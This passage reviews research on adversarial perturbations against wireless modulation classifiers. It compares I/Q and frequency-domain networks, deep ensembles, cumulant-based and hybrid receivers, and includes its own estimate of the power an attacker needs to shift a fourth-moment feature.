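That paper, *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021), tests transfer in both directions for four network designs: fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, and combined convolutional and recurrent. The table shows accuracy on four modulations from RML2018.01a (on-off keying, 8ASK, BPSK and FM) at an SPR of 8 dB. Clean accuracy was above 98% for every network.

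| Design | FGSM on the I/Q network: I/Q network | Same attack: frequency network | BIM on the frequency network: frequency network | Same attack: I/Q network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 51.74% | 70.67% | 43.04% | 63.63% |
| Convolutional | 43.81% | 87.18% | 61.51% | 74.17% |
| Recurrent | 54.19% | 85.55% | 68.02% | 74.65% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 25.87% | 40.36% | 15.37% | 63.38% |

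The perturbation always does less damage after transfer, but the protection is uneven. The frequency version of the last design falls to 40.36% accuracy under an attack not aimed at it. Some of the direct attacks also look weak. BIM leaves the convolutional frequency network with 59.89% accuracy at an SPR of 13 dB and 61.51% at 8 dB, even though the attacker has three times the power at 8 dB.

The differences between network designs suggest why transfer fails. The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, and the Fourier transform is the same kind of multiplication, so any such network that reads spectra is equivalent to one that reads I/Q samples with different first-layer weights. Switching to the spectrum should therefore change little, and in the 2020 experiment the fully connected network gained the least, an average of 10.77 percentage points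 under FGSM. The convolutional network gained 38.32 points. Its short filters compare neighbouring inputs, and neighbouring frequencies carry different patterns from neighbouring moments in time, so the I/Q and spectrum versions of the network are likely to learn different features, with different weaknesses.

Changing the network design while keeping the I/Q input also weakens transfer. On the CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK signals, Sahay and colleagues found that BIM perturbations from the other three designs had almost no effect on the convolutional-recurrent network as long as the perturbation was no more than about 1 dB above the noise. By contrast, *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) reports that perturbations calculated on a substitute network lowered the performance of both a convolutional and a recurrent classifier by 60%, so a defender cannot rely on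 a different design alone.

### An ensemble of both kinds

The 2021 paper combines these networks in what it calls an assorted deep ensemble. With the published settings, four networks read I/Q samples and four read the spectrum, and they use the convolutional and convolutional-recurrent designs. Each trains on 30 noisy copies of every training signal. The receiver runs all eight and averages their output probabilities:

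p(x) = (1/8) · [Σᵢ fᵢ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ(Fx)],

where the fᵢ are the I/Q networks, the gᵢ are the frequency networks and F is the Fourier transform.

In the main test, the attacker knew neither the networks nor their inputs and calculated perturbations using VT-CNN2. The table gives accuracy under BIM at an SPR of 10 dB, for the 18 dB signals modulated with CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 or QPSK.

| Receiver | Accuracy under attack |
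|---|---|
| VT-CNN2, undefended | 22.23% |
| Ensemble of one design and one input type | 25.94% |
| Training with random noise | 47.86% |
| Autoencoder pre-training | 65.33% |
| Assorted deep ensemble | 90.53% |

The second row shows that the number of networks matters much less than their variety. The ordinary ensemble was probably a group of VT-CNN2 copies. Under the highest-confidence versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack on I/Q samples, its accuracy was almost identical to VT-CNN2's (for example, 86.31% versus 86.14%). The comparison therefore favors the assorted ensemble, whose members all differ from the network the attacker used.

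Another reason for caution about those Carlini and Wagner results is that the attack did not always work on the model it targeted. The attack can be set to require misclassification by a larger margin, which usually helps a perturbation transfer to other models. At the largest margin, the I/Q attack mostly failed on its own target, VT-CNN2, which still classified 94.13% of signals correctly. The ensemble's 99.25% accuracy in that test is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Its 99.67% accuracy with no extra margin is stronger evidence, because VT-CNN2 scored only 16.53% there.

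These results all come from four modulations at high SNR, none of them QAM. Sahay and colleagues chose these modulations because both kinds of network classified them well. On the RML2018.01a signals, the assorted ensemble did about as well as autoencoder pre-training. Sahay and colleagues did not calculate perturbations on one of the ensemble's own members, though they expected the defense to remain effective.

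### Are older classifiers any safer?

If the networks' learned features are the weak point, a classifier without them might be immune. The evidence is mixed.

*Automatic modulation classification*, a 2026 master's thesis from North-West University in South Africa, compared a deep network with three older methods: a likelihood test, a clustering classifier, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that reads cumulants. The signals had only Gaussian noise. The attacker had full knowledge of the deep network and no knowledge of the older methods. Perturbations from PGD and from a one-step gradient method greatly lowered the network's accuracy but did not significantly change the older methods' accuracy. DeepFool perturbations, however, significantly lowered the accuracy of every classifier.

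Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, concluded that conventional classifiers were "equally vulnerable" to perturbations calculated on a neural network. They used the eight digital modulations of RML2016.10a and calculated Carlini and Wagner perturbations on a network with four fully connected hidden layers. They then passed the perturbed signals to eight conventional classifiers, including nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, naive Bayes, decision trees and boosting. They plot the accuracy of the network and all eight classifiers before and after the attack.

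Both experiments include a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the one in the thesis uses cumulants while the one tested by Usama and colleagues uses the 256 raw I/Q values. The input may therefore matter more than whether the classifier is a neural network. The attack methods also differ, which could explain the results just as well. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method, the two attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, both transferred to older classifiers, but PGD did not. This is surprising because a perturbation that barely fools one classifier should normally transfer badly. DeepFool has no fixed power limit, so some of its perturbations may have been stronger.

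Neither experiment attacked an older classifier directly. Maroto and colleagues did so in 2021, when they included logistic regression on higher-order cumulants as the third classifier in the white-box PGD test described earlier for the two networks. The test used BPSK, QPSK, 16QAM and 64QAM signals with 1,024 samples and an SNR of 20 dB.

| Classifier | No attack | SPR 25 dB | SPR 20 dB | SPR 15 dB |
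|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulants | 97.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | 100% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| ResNet | 100% | 39.3% | 27.9% | 15.2% |

The cumulant classifier was the least accurate at every perturbation strength. Adding noise after the perturbation did not help, and accuracy at 25 dB was then 27.3%. Maroto and colleagues explain that cumulants depend on correlations in the signal. Natural noise averages out because it is uncorrelated with the signal, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that is correlated with it.

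### How little power shifts a cumulant

The calculation below, which is not from a published source, estimates the size of this effect for one feature and one pair of modulations. It assumes noiseless symbols, one sample per symbol, exact averages over all constellation points, and an attacker who knows the transmitted symbols.

For a symbol s, the normalized fourth moment is

κ = E[|s|⁴] / (E[|s|²])².

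κ is 1.320 for 16QAM and 1.381 for 64QAM. For these constellations, κ equals C₄₂ + 2 at a power of 1, so it carries the same information as C₄₂. A classifier that uses only κ would place its threshold at the midpoint, 1.350, which is 0.0305 from either value.

Adding a small perturbation δ to each symbol changes κ by approximately

Δκ ≈ 4 · E[(|s|² − κ) · Re(s*δ)],

where Re(s*δ) measures how far δ pushes the symbol outwards. For a given power, the largest change comes from making δ proportional to (|s|² − κ)s. To raise the κ of a 16QAM signal, the attacker moves the four corner points outwards and the other twelve inwards. If the perturbation has a power of ε², the change is

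Δκ ≈ 4ε · √(E[|s|⁶] − κ²) = 4ε · √(1.960 − 1.742) ≈ 1.87ε.

Moving a 16QAM signal to the midpoint takes ε = 0.0163, which corresponds to a power of 0.00027 and an SPR of about 36 dB. The corner points move by 0.023 and the others by less. Moving a 64QAM signal to the midpoint takes less power, at an SPR of about 37 dB. If the attack caps how much each I and Q value can change, the SPR for 16QAM is 35 dB.

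Shifting the likelihood rule takes an SPR of about 20 dB by the earlier calculation, which is about 37 times the perturbation power needed to defeat the fourth moment. After a perturbation at an SPR of 36 dB, the two constellations are still clearly different, but the fourth moment, a single average, can no longer be used to tell them apart.

The same formula explains why a transferred perturbation can have almost no effect on a cumulant classifier. A perturbation aimed at κ at an SPR of 20 dB changes it by about 0.19, three times the gap between the values for 16QAM and 64QAM. Gaussian noise of the same power changes κ by about 0.013 on average, less than half the distance from either value to their midpoint. There is no reason to expect a perturbation calculated for a deep network to follow (|s|² − κ)s, so its effect on κ may be closer to that of noise.

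Real windows do not provide exact averages. In 128 noiseless 16QAM symbols, the random choice of symbols alone gives κ a standard deviation of about 0.043, which would put roughly a quarter of unattacked signals on the wrong side of the midpoint. With 16 symbols, about 40% would be on the wrong side. Practical classifiers therefore combine several cumulants, and the 36 dB figure indicates the feature's sensitivity, not the exact power needed against each window.

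The calculation also explains only part of Maroto and colleagues' result. If the classifier got every 16QAM and 64QAM signal wrong, its accuracy on their four classes could still be 50%. The measured accuracy was 27.8% at 25 dB, so the attack also fooled the classifier on many BPSK or QPSK signals. Every symbol in those two constellations has the same amplitude, so |s|² equals κ and the first-order change in κ is zero. Those errors must have come from another cumulant or from the way the classifier weighted the cumulants.

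### Hybrid receivers under attack and in noise

The North-West University thesis also tested a hybrid receiver under attack. In this receiver, a support vector machine sends each signal to either the deep network or the nearest-neighbour classifier that uses cumulants.

On clean signals, the hybrid performed about as well as the deep network. It was clearly more robust than the deep network under the one-step attack, modestly more robust under PGD, and marginally more robust under DeepFool. The PGD perturbations hardly affected the cumulant classifier, so if the switch had sent every perturbed signal there, the hybrid would have been about as accurate as that classifier is without an attack. The hybrid was less accurate than that, so the switch must often have sent perturbed signals to the deep network. The robustness of this kind of hybrid depends on how well its switch detects perturbed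 signals, and these attacks were not designed to fool the switch.

Other hybrids are designed to stay accurate in noise, which is what their developers mean by "robust". Triaridis and colleagues added cumulants to constellation images and raised accuracy from 98.40% to 99.23% in a test with eight modulations at SNRs from 0 to 15 dB. *MCANet* (2025) combines time-domain signals with frequency-domain images for noisy conditions. These results do not measure resistance to a calculated perturbation.

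The most detailed test of this kind is by Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Meets Classical*. They trained a small convolutional network and a cumulant classifier on RML2016.10a, and a final stage that weighs the output probabilities of both. The network is better on weak signals and cumulants are better on strong ones:

| Classifier | All SNRs | SNR of 0 dB or less | SNR of 6 dB or more |
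|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.7% | 33.6% | 76.2% |
| Best cumulant classifier | 50.7% | 24.1% | 84.3% |
| Combination | 55.8% | 33.7% | 83.5% |

Combining features raises clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. The whole system has about 200,000 network weights and runs on a single processor core, so it needs little extra computation.

Yin and colleagues tested their system under radio conditions that changed after training, but not under attack. A simulated reflection lowered accuracy to 40.9% for the network and 46.9% for the cumulant classifier combined with it. The trained combination scored 47.0%, while a plain average of the two outputs scored 50.5%. The final stage had learned how much to rely on the network under the old conditions, and it kept relying on the network after it became unreliable. An attack on the network could make this problem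 worse, because a perturbed network may be wrong with high confidence, and a combiner trained only on clean signals has not learned to discount such answers.

### An attacker who knows every member

An attacker who knows that a classifier takes the spectrum as input can still attack it, because the classifier is equivalent to an I/Q network whose first step is a fixed Fourier transform. The transform is linear, so the spectrum of a perturbed signal is the sum of the signal's spectrum and the perturbation's. It is also invertible, so the attacker can calculate the most damaging change to the spectrum and convert it back into a waveform to transmit. The conversion preserves the ratio of signal power to perturbation power, so the attacker needs no extra power.

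For the eight-network ensemble, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, after an extra multiplication for the frequency networks:

∇p(x) = (1/8) · [Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(x) + Σᵢ Fᴴ∇gᵢ(Fx)],

where Fᴴ is the conjugate transpose of F. Each step of a joint attack costs about eight times as much computation as a step against one member of average size. Cumulants, cyclic autocorrelations and likelihoods are also smooth functions of the samples, so they can go into the same calculation. A nearest-neighbour classifier or a set of decision trees has no useful gradient, but the attacker can target the features that it reads, or replace it with a smooth substitute.

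A simplified case shows how much less power a joint attack needs than an attack on one member. Suppose the receiver averages the class scores of K linear classifiers. All give the correct class the same lead and are equally sensitive to perturbations, but in perpendicular directions. A perturbation aimed at one member reduces the average lead by only 1/K as much as it reduces that member's lead, so fooling the ensemble this way takes K² times the power needed to fool the member alone. A perturbation aimed at all the members together takes only K times that power. With eight members, testing only the single-member attack would suggest that the ensemble adds 18 dB of protection, when it actually adds 9 dB. The overestimate is even larger if the receiver averages probabilities instead of scores, because one fooled member then cannot change the decision when the other seven are confident and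 correct.

The 9 dB figure is also optimistic for a real ensemble, because its members learn the same task from the same data and share some weaknesses. In their paper on filtered smoothing, Zhang and colleagues list classifier ensembles among the defenses without guarantees and write that most such defenses fail against stronger adaptive attacks.

Adding a cumulant classifier makes the attack only slightly harder for dense constellations. At an SPR of 20 dB, an attacker needs less than 3% of the perturbation power to move the fourth moment of a 16QAM signal to the midpoint, and can use the rest against the networks. A likelihood test is a better addition because changing its result takes far more power, but it requires a good channel estimate.

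An attacker can prepare for a combined receiver without knowing its weights. The datasets are public and only a few types of feature are in common use, so the attacker could train a substitute ensemble that covers most of them and design perturbations against its average output. *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* already includes a version of its attack that uses meta-learning to make perturbations transfer better. Sahay and colleagues did not test against a substitute ensemble, so their 90.53% may not hold against one.

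A combined receiver does stop a perturbation prepared for one familiar network, such as VT-CNN2, by an attacker who cannot find out what the receiver uses. This attacker can be realistic, since a transmitter that perturbs its own signal to hide its modulation rarely knows what an eavesdropper runs. Maroto and colleagues point out that such a perturbation would fail if several eavesdroppers used different classifiers. Against that transmitter, an eavesdropper with varied features has a real advantage, at least for simple constellations at high SNR, and loses little or no clean accuracy.
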